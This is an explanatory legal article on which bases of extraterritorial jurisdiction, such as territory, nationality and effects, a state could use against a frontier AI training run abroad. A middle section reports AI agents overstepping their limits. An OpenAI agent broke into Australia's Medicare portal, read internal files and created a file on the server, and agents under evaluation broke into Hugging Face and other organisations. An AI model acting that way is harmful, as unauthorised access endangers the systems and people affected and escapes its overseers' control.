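# Bases of Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Frontier AI Projects Abroad

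## What jurisdiction means and which parts of an AI project it can attach to

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules, judge people by them and compel obedience. Extraterritorial jurisdiction is that authority over persons, property or conduct beyond the state's borders, and it is more common than the word suggests. The examples in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* include the competition laws that many states apply to foreign conduct with anticompetitive effects in their own markets, and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which makes it a crime for an American to bribe a foreign official abroad.

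No general treaty governs jurisdiction. The rules are customary, as Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law*. According to Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018) in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, a customary rule requires a general and consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal right or obligation, known as *opinio juris*. Restraint that a state shows only out of respect for other states is comity, which does not create a customary rule.

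The question arises for artificial intelligence because a frontier training run, the computation that produces a model at or near the limit of current capability, needs a great many specialised computers, and these can be in a different country from the developer's engineers, owners or future customers. A state that wants to forbid or suspend such runs by law (a halt statute) may therefore find that the run it cares about is abroad. Below, "regulating state" means the state that wants to stop the run, and "host state" means the state where the computers are.

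### Making law, judging and compelling

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* in 2018. Its sections on jurisdiction discuss the practice of more than 50 countries besides the United States, according to *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)* (Dodge, 2018), by one of the three drafters of those sections. The drafters separated three kinds of authority because each has its own limits. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mostly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, for instance by arrest, seizure or search.

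Enforcement has the strictest limit, since a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent. Prescription has no such territorial limit. A police officer who makes an arrest in a foreign city exercises power that belongs to the local government, whereas a statute that forbids a citizen to pay bribes there only means that she may be punished when she comes home. Similarly, a halt statute could validly make a run in the host state unlawful under the regulating state's law, but the regulating state's inspectors could not enter the data centre to stop it without the host state's consent. The statute's practical force would then depend on which people and property the regulating state can physically reach, or on what help the host state chooses to give.

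Scholars disagree about whether customary international law limits jurisdiction to adjudicate. Dodge and colleagues hold that it does not, apart from the immunities that protect states and some officials from suit. They point to how states react to one another's courts. French courts hear cases merely because the plaintiff is French, and American courts hear cases against people who received the court papers while passing through the country. Other states regard both practices as exorbitant, but they decline to enforce the judgments rather than protest that France or the United States has broken international law. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, is less sure and argues that custom at least potentially limits adjudication too. Either way, a state whose court gave judgment against a foreign AI developer could not count on any other country to enforce it.

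### The Lotus case

Discussions of prescription usually start with the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested, and the two governments agreed to put the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

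France argued that Turkey needed a title to jurisdiction that international law recognised. Turkey argued that it was free to prosecute unless some rule forbade it. In September 1927 the judges divided equally, and the President, Max Huber, decided the case for Turkey with his casting vote. Many accounts give the vote as seven to six because they count the casting vote as a seventh. One of the six dissenters, the American judge Moore, did not reject Turkey's general position. He objected only to the link between the prosecution and an article of the Turkish penal code that covered offences by foreigners abroad against Turkey or its subjects.

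Two statements in the judgment still matter. The first is that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. The second is that, when a state acts within its own territory, international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion" to extend its laws to persons, property and acts abroad, unless a specific rule prohibits it. Judge Loder, who dissented, described this second position as the view that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established Custom".

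The second statement is usually called a dictum, a remark that the decision did not strictly need, and there is a good case for the label because the Court had a narrower ground available. Demons's negligence took place on the *Lotus*, but its effects occurred on the *Boz-Kourt*, and the Court treated a ship on the high seas as if it were territory of its flag state. Turkey could thus regard the offence as committed on Turkish territory. France could also prosecute, and each state could deal with the whole incident because the act and its effect were legally inseparable.

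The same judgment also shows how prescription differs from enforcement. The Court observed that if a warship of one country had been at the scene and sent an officer aboard the other country's vessel to take evidence, that would "undoubtedly" have broken international law. But once the *Lotus* had reached Constantinople, Turkey could arrest, try and convict the French officer for the same events.

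### From freedom to a list of bases

Read literally, the *Lotus* dictum would let a state regulate a foreign training run without any link to it, as long as no rule prohibited the regulation. Few specialists now accept that reading. Resar recounts in *Self-Protection in World Society* that, amid growing disputes over jurisdiction in the 1930s, a group of international lawyers formed the Harvard Research Project and drafted a convention with five permissive rules. Under the draft, a state may apply its law abroad only if one of these rules covers the case. The draft never became a treaty, but Ryngaert finds that state practice tends to follow it and that the "liberal approach" of the *Lotus* judgment does not fully reflect what states do.

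*Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) points to two habits of states as evidence that custom limits how far they may regulate abroad. First, a state that extends its regulation abroad asserts a legal basis for doing so, which would be unnecessary if it were free to regulate whatever it liked. Second, states object to exorbitant claims over what foreigners do outside the claimant's territory. The practice on adjudication lacks such objections, which explains why the same test for custom can yield a limit on regulation but none on adjudication. Van Benthem and colleagues, a group of European and Chinese experts, agree with the American drafters on this point, which gives the conclusion some additional weight.

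Two sets of interests, which Resar identifies in the *Lotus* judgment, are reasons to limit jurisdiction. States want to make law for their own territory without interference, and individuals may not know the laws of a country they have never visited and have no say in making them. Both sets of interests would be at stake if any state could criminalise a research job anywhere.

Section 407 of the *Restatement (Fourth)* contains the rule in its current American form. As Dodge quotes it, customary international law lets a state prescribe where a "genuine connection" ties that state to "the subject of the regulation". Six recognised bases usually supply the connection:

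- Territory: a state may regulate conduct on its own territory, including conduct that begins there and ends abroad (subjective territoriality) or begins abroad and ends there (objective territoriality).
- Effects: a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory.
- Nationality, or active personality: a state may regulate what its own nationals, including its companies, do abroad.
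- Passive personality: a state may regulate certain conduct abroad that harms its nationals, terrorism being the least disputed case.
- The protective principle: a state may regulate foreigners' acts abroad that are directed against its security or a small class of other essential interests, as espionage and counterfeiting are.
- Universal jurisdiction: any state may prohibit certain grave offences, such as piracy, genocide and torture, without any link to them.

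Some authors count five bases of jurisdiction because they treat effects jurisdiction as a form of territorial jurisdiction. Universal jurisdiction is the only basis that requires no connection between the state and the conduct.

Ryngaert regrets that the rule's drafters did not define "genuine connection" further, and he doubts that every territorial link would qualify. His example is a payment between foreigners whose only link to the United States is that a bank there clears the dollars. New bases of jurisdiction can also develop if enough states act on them and others accept it, and some accepted claims, such as those over ships and aircraft, already fit none of the six listed bases neatly.

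Customary international law does not rank the bases of jurisdiction. If two states each have a genuine connection, both may regulate, and the Transnational Litigation Blog notes that custom has no rule for deciding which claim prevails. The *Restatement (Third)* of 1987 required states to weigh their interests against those of other states case by case. The 2018 edition dropped this as a requirement of international law, citing too little state practice to support it. Ryngaert, who would prefer a limit of that kind, agrees that custom does not require it. The host state's approval of a training run therefore does not, on its own, defeat another state's claim to prescribe rules for it, and the developer may face two laws at once.

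### An invented case and its parts

The bases are easier to compare on a single set of facts. The following case is invented and is not based on any real company or country.

An AI developer was first incorporated in the regulating state, which then adopted a halt statute forbidding training runs above a stated amount of computation. The developer has since moved its incorporation to the host state, where it is now training a model above that limit, as the host state's law allows. Of its 200 staff, 80 are citizens of the regulating state, and 20 of those still work from there. A parent company in the regulating state owns 60 per cent of the developer, and engineers in the regulating state designed the chips. The model is not yet on sale.

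A lawyer needs a more specific target than "the project". Section 402 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* distinguishes conduct, the status of persons, interests in things, and the activities of nationals. A training run involves all of these, in different places. The model weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the finished model behaves, are a thing in the form of a file. A developer can copy that file across a border, which it cannot do with a data centre.

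| Part of the project | Facts in the running example | Basis that the regulating state might try |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | All in the host state | None directly |
| Staff | 80 of 200 are its citizens; 20 of those work from its territory | Nationality for the 80, territory for the 20 |
| Company | Now has its incorporation in the host state | Nationality, if the old tie still counts |
| Owners | A parent in the regulating state holds 60% | Territory and nationality, over the parent itself |
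| Chips and software | Chip design took place in the regulating state | No settled basis; the state would have to argue that origin is a genuine connection |
| Model weights | Take shape on computers in the host state | Territory, if a copy enters the regulating state |
| Customers | None yet | Territory or effects, once sales begin |
| Victims | None yet | Effects, passive personality or the protective principle |

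The computers are the part of an AI project most closely tied to one place, the host state, though the work they do can be spread across borders. Van Benthem and colleagues, writing about data processing in general and not AI training, observe that an operator can divide the work among servers in several countries, which makes it hard for regulators to say where it happened. They see a resulting shift from the place where processing occurs towards the place where its results appear. In the running example, all the computers are in one country, so the regulating state cannot claim that part of the computation took place at home, and this makes its position harder.

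Section 407 requires a connection to "the subject of the regulation", so jurisdiction depends heavily on what exactly the statute regulates. If a law forbids citizens to work on large training runs, its subject is the citizens' work, and the connection to the 80 citizens is clear. If a law forbids the run itself, its subject also includes the 120 other employees, the foreign company and the machines, and the link to the 80 citizens does not obviously justify regulating the rest.

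The regulating state's lawyers could cite the *Lotus* judgment, in which the Court let Turkey exercise jurisdiction over the whole incident based on what happened aboard one ship. The developer's lawyers would reply that the Court did so because neither half of that offence existed without the other. A training run is not obviously like that, since the computers in the host state might well keep running if the 20 people who work from the regulating state stopped tomorrow.

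## Territory: training abroad that is directed from home

The 20 employees who work from the regulating state are on its territory, and few people dispute that a state may regulate what happens there. But the machines that carry out their instructions are in the host state, so the employees' conduct begins in the regulating state and ends in the host state. The natural basis for the regulating state's claim is therefore subjective rather than objective territoriality.

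Under section 9 of the German Criminal Code, an offence takes place both where the offender acted and where its result occurred, if that result is an element of the offence. If someone in Germany posts a poisoned cake to a person in the United States, who eats it and falls ill, German courts can try the sender because she acted in Germany, and American courts can try her because the victim fell ill in the United States. If she had posted the cake from the United States to Germany, German courts would still have jurisdiction because the victim would have fallen ill in Germany.

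Van Benthem and colleagues describe the territorial principle as following a "constituent elements" approach, under which at least one element of the offence must occur on the state's territory. An element is a fact that the prosecution must prove to convict. If no element occurs there, the state has to rely on effects, which are a separate basis for jurisdiction.

The regulating state therefore has some control over the strength of its claim, because its legislature defines the elements of the offence. If the halt statute makes it an offence to operate computers above the stated limit, the offence happens entirely in the host state. If the statute instead makes it an offence to direct a training run above that limit, the 20 employees commit part of the offence in the regulating state. A legislature could not create jurisdiction by adding trivial elements, since customary international law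 still requires a genuine connection, but directing a training run is not a trivial part of it.

### How little conduct at home can suffice

Courts have upheld prosecutions for frauds run from their own country even when the victims and their losses were abroad. In *Libman v The Queen* (1985), salespeople in a Toronto telephone room used false statements to sell Americans shares in supposed gold-mining companies, and the buyers sent their money to Central America. The Supreme Court of Canada let the fraud prosecution go ahead because a significant portion of the activities making up the offence took place in Canada. It required a "real and substantial link" between the offence and the country. In *Pasquantino v United States* (2005), smugglers in New York ordered liquor by telephone from shops in Maryland and took it into Canada without paying Canadian tax. The US Supreme Court upheld their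 convictions for wire fraud, although the victim was the Canadian treasury.

An agreement can also be enough. A US federal conspiracy statute lets prosecutors charge someone who plots inside the United States to commit murder or kidnapping abroad, wherever the other plotters are, if one of them does something in the United States to further the plan. The thinnest link is a transmission, such as an email. In their joint guide to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission treat an email sent from, to or through the United States as a use of interstate commerce, which is one element of the bribery offence for the companies that the statute covers. *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Li 2022) discusses regulation based on such fleeting connections as one of the inconsistencies of a system built on territory. Ryngaert has similar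 doubts about jurisdiction based on payments that merely clear through an American bank.

These precedents support a halt statute less than they seem to. Fraud and murder are crimes almost everywhere, so the other country had little reason to object, whereas the host state in the running example allows the training run.

Domestic laws differ on whether the act abroad must also be a crime where it takes place. Under section 1A of the English Criminal Law Act 1977, a conspiracy in England to do something abroad is an offence only if the planned act is also a crime where it is to happen. An English-style rule would therefore not cover the 20 employees. Under German law, someone who acts in Germany to help with conduct abroad that German law treats as an offence is punishable even if that conduct is lawful there.

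Germany has already had trouble with this rule in stem cell research. Its Stem Cell Act of 2002 restricted the import and use of human embryonic stem cells, and German scientists who worked with foreign laboratories feared prosecution for taking part in experiments that were legal there. In 2008 the German parliament limited the Act to importing stem cells and using cells that are in Germany. The case closely parallels remote work on a training run, and it suggests that a state may choose not to apply its law to its own researchers, for their sake, even where it could.

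### From the code to the weights

A state can nearly always regulate the individual steps in directing a foreign training run from home, because the people taking them are on its territory. Steps vary considerably in whether they also give the state a basis for jurisdiction over the rest of the run.

Writing the training code happens entirely at home, but on its own it is a weak link to any particular run. The code specifies the model's structure, the order in which it processes data and how each batch changes the weights. Engineers may write it months before the run, and the same code can often train a small, lawful model or a very large one. The link is stronger if the statute requires proof that the author knew what the code was for.

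An engineer in the home state submits a training job by sending a command to a scheduler, a program that assigns the work to machines in the data centre. As when someone posts a poisoned cake to a victim in another country, the act that starts the process happens at home and the consequences follow abroad. This is probably the clearest doctrinal case of subjective territoriality in the whole process. It is also the easiest to avoid, because a colleague in the host state can send the same command.

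Large training runs last for weeks or months. During that time, engineers watch the model's error rate, replace failed machines, restart from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and sometimes change how fast the model learns. If staff in the regulating state do this work every day, their conduct there is continuous rather than limited to a single message. The link is strongest if the run would fail without them, because the regulating state could then argue, as Turkey successfully did in the *Lotus* case, that the conduct in the two states is inseparable. That argument is much weaker if staff in the host state can do the same work.

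**Paying for compute.** Someone directing a training run abroad from home may instruct a bank to pay the data centre's operator. States readily regulate outgoing payments, and a legislature can make the payment itself an offence. Under the UN convention on terrorist financing, a financier commits the offence even if nobody ever uses the money. A closer example is a US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025. It barred US persons, including anyone in the United States, from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models above stated amounts of training computation. The rule covered investment, not purchases of computing time, but the same technique would work for those purchases. It gives the regulating state a strong basis for jurisdiction over the payer but only a modest one over the training run.

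**Holding or receiving the weights.** A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can carry in under half an hour. If the statute forbids anyone to receive weights from an unlicensed run, the offence is completed at home and objective territoriality applies. The state can regulate the copy, but the run may be over by then. The 20 can also avoid the offence by leaving the weights in the host state and using the model over a network.

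### What states and experts say about cyberspace

Van Benthem and colleagues hold that the customary rules of jurisdiction apply to information technology without separate proof that states accept them there. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, takes the same approach and accepts that a state has territorial jurisdiction over cyber activities that begin or end on its territory. A UN group of governmental experts affirmed in 2015 that states have jurisdiction over the information infrastructure on their territory, which supports the host state's claim to regulate data centres there.

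The shift in practice towards objective territoriality, however, is not much help to the regulating state. Van Benthem and colleagues give two reasons for it besides the difficulty of locating cloud processing. The first is forum shopping, since an operator can choose the law that governs its servers by choosing where to put them. The second is that a country which only houses a server may have little interest in what it does, whereas the country where the results appear has a real interest. They cite the data protection laws of the EU and China as examples. The first reason fits the developer in the running example rather well, but the second does not, because a frontier data centre uses so much of the host state's land and electricity that the host state is likely to care what happens there.

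The EU's data protection law also contains the closest existing parallel to a claim of jurisdiction over work abroad that is directed from home. Article 3(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice read the same words broadly under an earlier directive. Google Inc. ran its search engine from California, but the court held that the processing fell within the activities of a Spanish subsidiary that sold advertising space. If a sales office can bring foreign processing under EU law, the case looks stronger for an office of 20 engineers who steer a training run. However, unlike Google's search engine, a model that is not yet on sale does not affect people in Spain.

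The cybercrime treaties are of limited use here. The Budapest Convention of 2001 had 78 parties by February 2025 (Scher-Zagier 2025, *Jurisdictional Creep*). Article 22 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over the treaty's offences committed on its territory. Parties must normally also cover offences committed on their ships and aircraft and, on certain conditions, by their nationals abroad. The Convention's explanatory report illustrates the territorial rule with an attack on a computer inside the state by someone outside it. The report does not discuss a person at home acting on a computer abroad, although the Convention allows parties to apply wider domestic rules.

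In any case, the Convention covers offences such as unauthorised access and interference with data, but the developer has permission to use the machines.

The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, and it takes effect shortly after 40 states ratify it. Article 22 repeats the territorial rule and also lets a state claim jurisdiction over offences against its nationals anywhere in the world. Scher-Zagier regards this as a major and unwise expansion. In his example, an American journalist reports on an insecure US database that exposes Russians' personal data, and Russia then asks Turkey to arrest her when she passes through Istanbul. The option would not help against a training run that has no victims yet, but it shows that states can agree by treaty to grounds for jurisdiction that are disputed under customary law. They could do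 the same for remote direction of training.

### Remote access and cloud customers in US law

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses chip exports, advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity to a customer in another country. It reasoned that the seller sends the user no commodity, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Companies based in China that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the rapid growth of chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

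Congress has been trying to change this. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a "foreign person" using a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item. The Senate had not voted on it as of late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

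The Bureau of Industry and Security then acted without the bill. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

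The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold, the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has statutory authority for all of this, partly because the Bureau had lobbied for the bill. Senator McCormick's office (2025) stated in December that the Bureau had "no authority to require a license" for this kind of training. Congress may settle the matter. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, by early December, the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which also restricts remote access by Chinese firms, to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

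Under the November rule, the user's location does not matter. The rule depends on the American origin of the chips and the location of the customer's headquarters, so it gives the regulating state no territorial argument in the running example. The House bill fits the example only in part, because the 20 employees are citizens, although their employer is now a foreign company and would count as a foreign person.

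The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of January 2024 would require US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. According to the National Law Review, providers and their foreign resellers would also have to report known cases of foreigners training large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty in January 2025, and the rule was still a proposal in March 2025. Under such a rule, the regulating state would learn of a foreign training run if the developer rented machines from one of that state's providers. The rule would not cover a developer that owns its data centre or rents from a local company.

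### A run split between several countries

If the developer moved some of the computation to a data centre in the regulating state, that state could plainly regulate the machines there. Its claim over the rest of the computation might depend on how the developer had designed the training run.

In the usual method, each site computes corrections to the same model from different data, and all the sites combine their corrections after every step. When one site stops, the others have to wait or reorganise. Other methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023), let each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, so losing a site does less damage. The *Lotus* argument fits the usual method much better. The argument extends the Court's reasoning, and a court might well reject it on the ground that the parts could have run separately.

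Splitting the run also makes a numerical limit easy to evade, because the share in each country may fall below it. The November rule addresses this by adding up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A halt statute could likewise forbid anyone at home to contribute to a run whose total exceeds the limit. The home share would then supply the territorial link, and the foreign share would only help to prove the offence.

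### Ships and satellites

A developer might prefer a place with no host state, such as the high seas. Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship there is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, apart from exceptional cases. This exclusivity may even limit the laws that other states can write. In the *Norstar* case (2019), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that Italy had breached the freedom of navigation by applying its criminal and customs laws to a Panamanian tanker that refuelled yachts on the high seas. The Tribunal added that criminalising a foreign ship's activities there would be a breach even without enforcement at sea, unless a treaty justified it. Seven judges dissented.

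If the majority is right, the regulating state may have less authority over a data centre on a foreign ship than over one in a foreign city. That state could still regulate people who direct the ship's computers from land. The developer would also have to keep the ship moving or far from shore, since a coastal state has sovereignty over the waters within 12 nautical miles and jurisdiction over fixed economic installations out to 200.

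Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the equivalent rule for satellites, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. Unlike the rule for ships, Article VIII does not describe this jurisdiction as exclusive. It is also harder to choose a convenient state of registration, because the Registration Convention of 1975 allows only a launching state to register the object. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. A regulating state with a popular launch site would therefore often be eligible, although if there are several launching states, they must agree on which one registers the object. Article VI of the 1967 treaty gives the regulating state a separate reason to legislate, because it requires states to authorise and continually supervise their private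 companies' activities in space.

The drafters of the Budapest Convention considered jurisdiction based on satellite registration and left it out, partly because a satellite usually only relays messages between two places on earth. That reason does not apply to training done on the satellite itself. For now, such training is only at the demonstration stage. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025.

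### The 20 employees, before and after they leave

Suppose the 20 employees submit jobs and steer the run from offices in the regulating state. That state can forbid them to do so, prosecute them if they continue, and seize their equipment without acting outside its territory. It also has a reasonable claim against the developer for what the company does through them, similar to the EU's rule about establishments. Its claim over the 180 employees who work elsewhere is much weaker and depends on showing that the run could not proceed without the home office. Even a successful prosecution might not stop the run.

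The developer can remove most of this exposure by moving 20 people to the host state, because their new conduct would then take place there. The regulating state could still prosecute them for what they did before they left, and a conspiracy statute might cover any agreement they made at home to continue the run from abroad. Neither charge would have much practical effect until one of them came back.

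A few smaller links to home could remain after the move, such as a code repository on a server there, payments by the parent company or a copy of the weights on an office computer. The developer can remove the server and the copy within days, and the payments would more easily support a rule about payments than a ban on the training run. Citizenship is the link that the 20 cannot remove by working elsewhere.

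## Effects: harm at home from training abroad

Even if all 20 employees moved to the host state, the regulating state would still worry that the finished model could do serious damage at home, which is the concern behind its halt statute. The effects doctrine is the basis of jurisdiction that fits this concern. Most of the law on it comes from competition cases, in which companies made agreements abroad that raised prices or cut supplies in another country.

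### The tests in competition law

The US Supreme Court held in *American Banana* (1909) that whether an act is lawful depends almost entirely on the law of the place where it happens. In 1945 a federal appeals court took a different view in *United States v Aluminum Company of America*, or *Alcoa*. Foreign aluminium producers had set up a Swiss company to fix production quotas, and from 1936 the quotas included their sales to the United States. Judge Learned Hand held that American competition law covered the agreement if the producers intended to affect imports and did affect them. Once the government had proved intent, the producers had to prove that there was no effect.

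In *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993), American states accused London reinsurers of agreeing to refuse cover for certain kinds of American policy. The Supreme Court applied US law because the reinsurers had intended their conduct to have a substantial effect in the United States, and it did. The reinsurers objected that British law allowed their conduct, but the Court saw no conflict because British law did not require it. A court that followed *Hartford Fire* would give the same answer to a developer who argued that the host state permits the training run.

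For foreign trade other than imports, a 1982 statute requires an effect on American commerce that is "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable". In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v Empagran* (2004), vitamin makers had fixed prices worldwide, and buyers in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in Washington. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover their claims if their losses were independent of the higher prices in the United States. By the same reasoning, a halt statute that relied on effects could protect people in the regulating state but not the rest of the world.

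The EU's courts took longer to accept effects as a basis for jurisdiction. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers outside the European Community had agreed on prices. The Court of Justice held that Community law applied, wherever the producers had made the agreement, because they had implemented it by selling in the Community. The developer in the running example has sold nothing, so this reasoning would not apply to it yet.

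*Gencor* (1999) is more useful to the regulating state. The European Commission prohibited two companies from combining their platinum mines in South Africa, although the South African competition authority had not objected. The EU's lower court upheld the prohibition because it was foreseeable that the merger would have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community. The immediate effect it identified was a change in the market that would make later abuses possible and economically rational, although no abuse had happened yet.

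The Court of Justice accepted this test in *Intel v Commission* (2017). Intel had paid Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay or cancel laptops that used a competitor's chips. The Court held that probable effects were enough to satisfy the foreseeability requirement.

Other states at first resisted the American claims. Canada, Australia and Japan protested or filed briefs in American courts, and Britain passed a blocking statute in 1980, partly in response to an American suit against a uranium cartel. China, Japan and Germany have since written effects jurisdiction into their own competition laws. Li concludes that the doctrine is most likely part of customary international law, at least for competition, though he notes that other scholars are more cautious. He also considers it unsettled whether a state must prove both intended and actual effects, and whether the actor must have wanted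 the effects for them to count as "intended" or whether reasonable foreseeability is enough.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows how the law treats harm that has already happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing and running code) broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a flaw in Medicare's statistics portal, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.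 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first dealt with the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

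Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were due before a joint parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney in October (The News International, *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*). That month, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents and acknowledged that such reporting was then voluntary (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

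Section 478.1 of Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to cause unauthorised access to data behind an access control. Under section 15.1, the offence covers conduct wholly outside Australia if a result occurs in Australia. A foreigner who acts wholly in a foreign country has a defence if that country has no corresponding offence. However, section 16.2 treats sending an electronic communication into Australia as conduct that occurs partly in Australia, so someone who hacked an Australian server from California probably could not use the defence. A foreign developer could use it if it only trained a model in a country where training is lawful.

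Fault is harder for a prosecutor to prove. Section 478.1 requires that the defendant intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. The prosecution can prove this against a company through its directors, its senior managers or a corporate culture that tolerated the offence. OpenAI has said that the breach was unintentional and that the company learned of it only in August.

The government announced its response on 10 November, accepting all 18 recommendations of a review by its agencies. It plans to legislate in 2027 for a new regulator, mandatory reporting and significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies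 after Medicare data hack*, an aggregator's copy of a news story and so weaker evidence, reports that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The Information Age account of 1 December mentions no charge.

If the server was in Australia, part of the offence took place there, so Australia did not need the effects doctrine. Ordinary territorial jurisdiction does not require substantial harm. The case would have been weaker under the effects doctrine, since Albanese himself called the incident's direct implications minor.

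### The agent's acts and the training run

The breach gives Australia jurisdiction over the agent's access to the portal, but not obviously over the training that produced the agent, which is what a halt statute regulates.

Training can itself affect computers outside the data centre. Early training usually involves predicting text from a stored collection and has no such effect. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. If those tasks involve the live internet, the training run sends commands to other people's machines. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports OpenAI's statement that its models interacted with several Australian government services during training and evaluation, including a crime-mapping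 tool in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A regulating state could reasonably forbid such contact with computers on its territory, even as part of a foreign training run. But a developer could comply by cutting the run off from the internet, or at least from that state's networks, and continue training. The claim therefore supports a containment rule much better than it supports a halt.

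The Australian review suggested an offence that would go further back, punishing a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. If the harm occurred in Australia, the offence would have a territorial link, even though the missing precautions might be ones that engineers should have taken in California months earlier. A state could therefore use one incident at home to judge how a foreign developer trains its models, but only after the harm had occurred, and a penalty for poor precautions would not prohibit the developer's next training run.

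Past incidents also help to show that more are foreseeable. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations targeted by its agents, according to The News International. A regulating state could cite this record to show that unsafe training leads to break-ins abroad. But these break-ins have mostly been small, and the record makes only similar ones foreseeable, whereas a halt statute is normally meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

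### A small chance of a very large loss

Suppose the regulating state's advisers estimate a 1 in 500 chance that the developer's model will cause a disaster in that state, killing 5 million people. The developer puts the chance at 1 in 5 million. For comparison, suppose fumes from a smelter just across the border have a 95 per cent chance of killing 20 people in the regulating state. All these figures are invented.

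| Foreign activity | Chance of harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Is the harm probable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter | 95% | 20 | 19 | Yes |
| Training run, advisers' estimate | 1 in 500 | 5 million | 10,000 | No |
| Training run, developer's estimate | 1 in 5 million | 5 million | 1 | No |

If "foreseeable" means "probable", the state may regulate the smelter but not the training run, even though the run has more than 500 times as many expected deaths on the advisers' figures. On those figures, a test based on expected harm (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) would let the state regulate both. On the developer's figures, the same test with a threshold of, say, 10 expected deaths would let the state regulate only the smelter.

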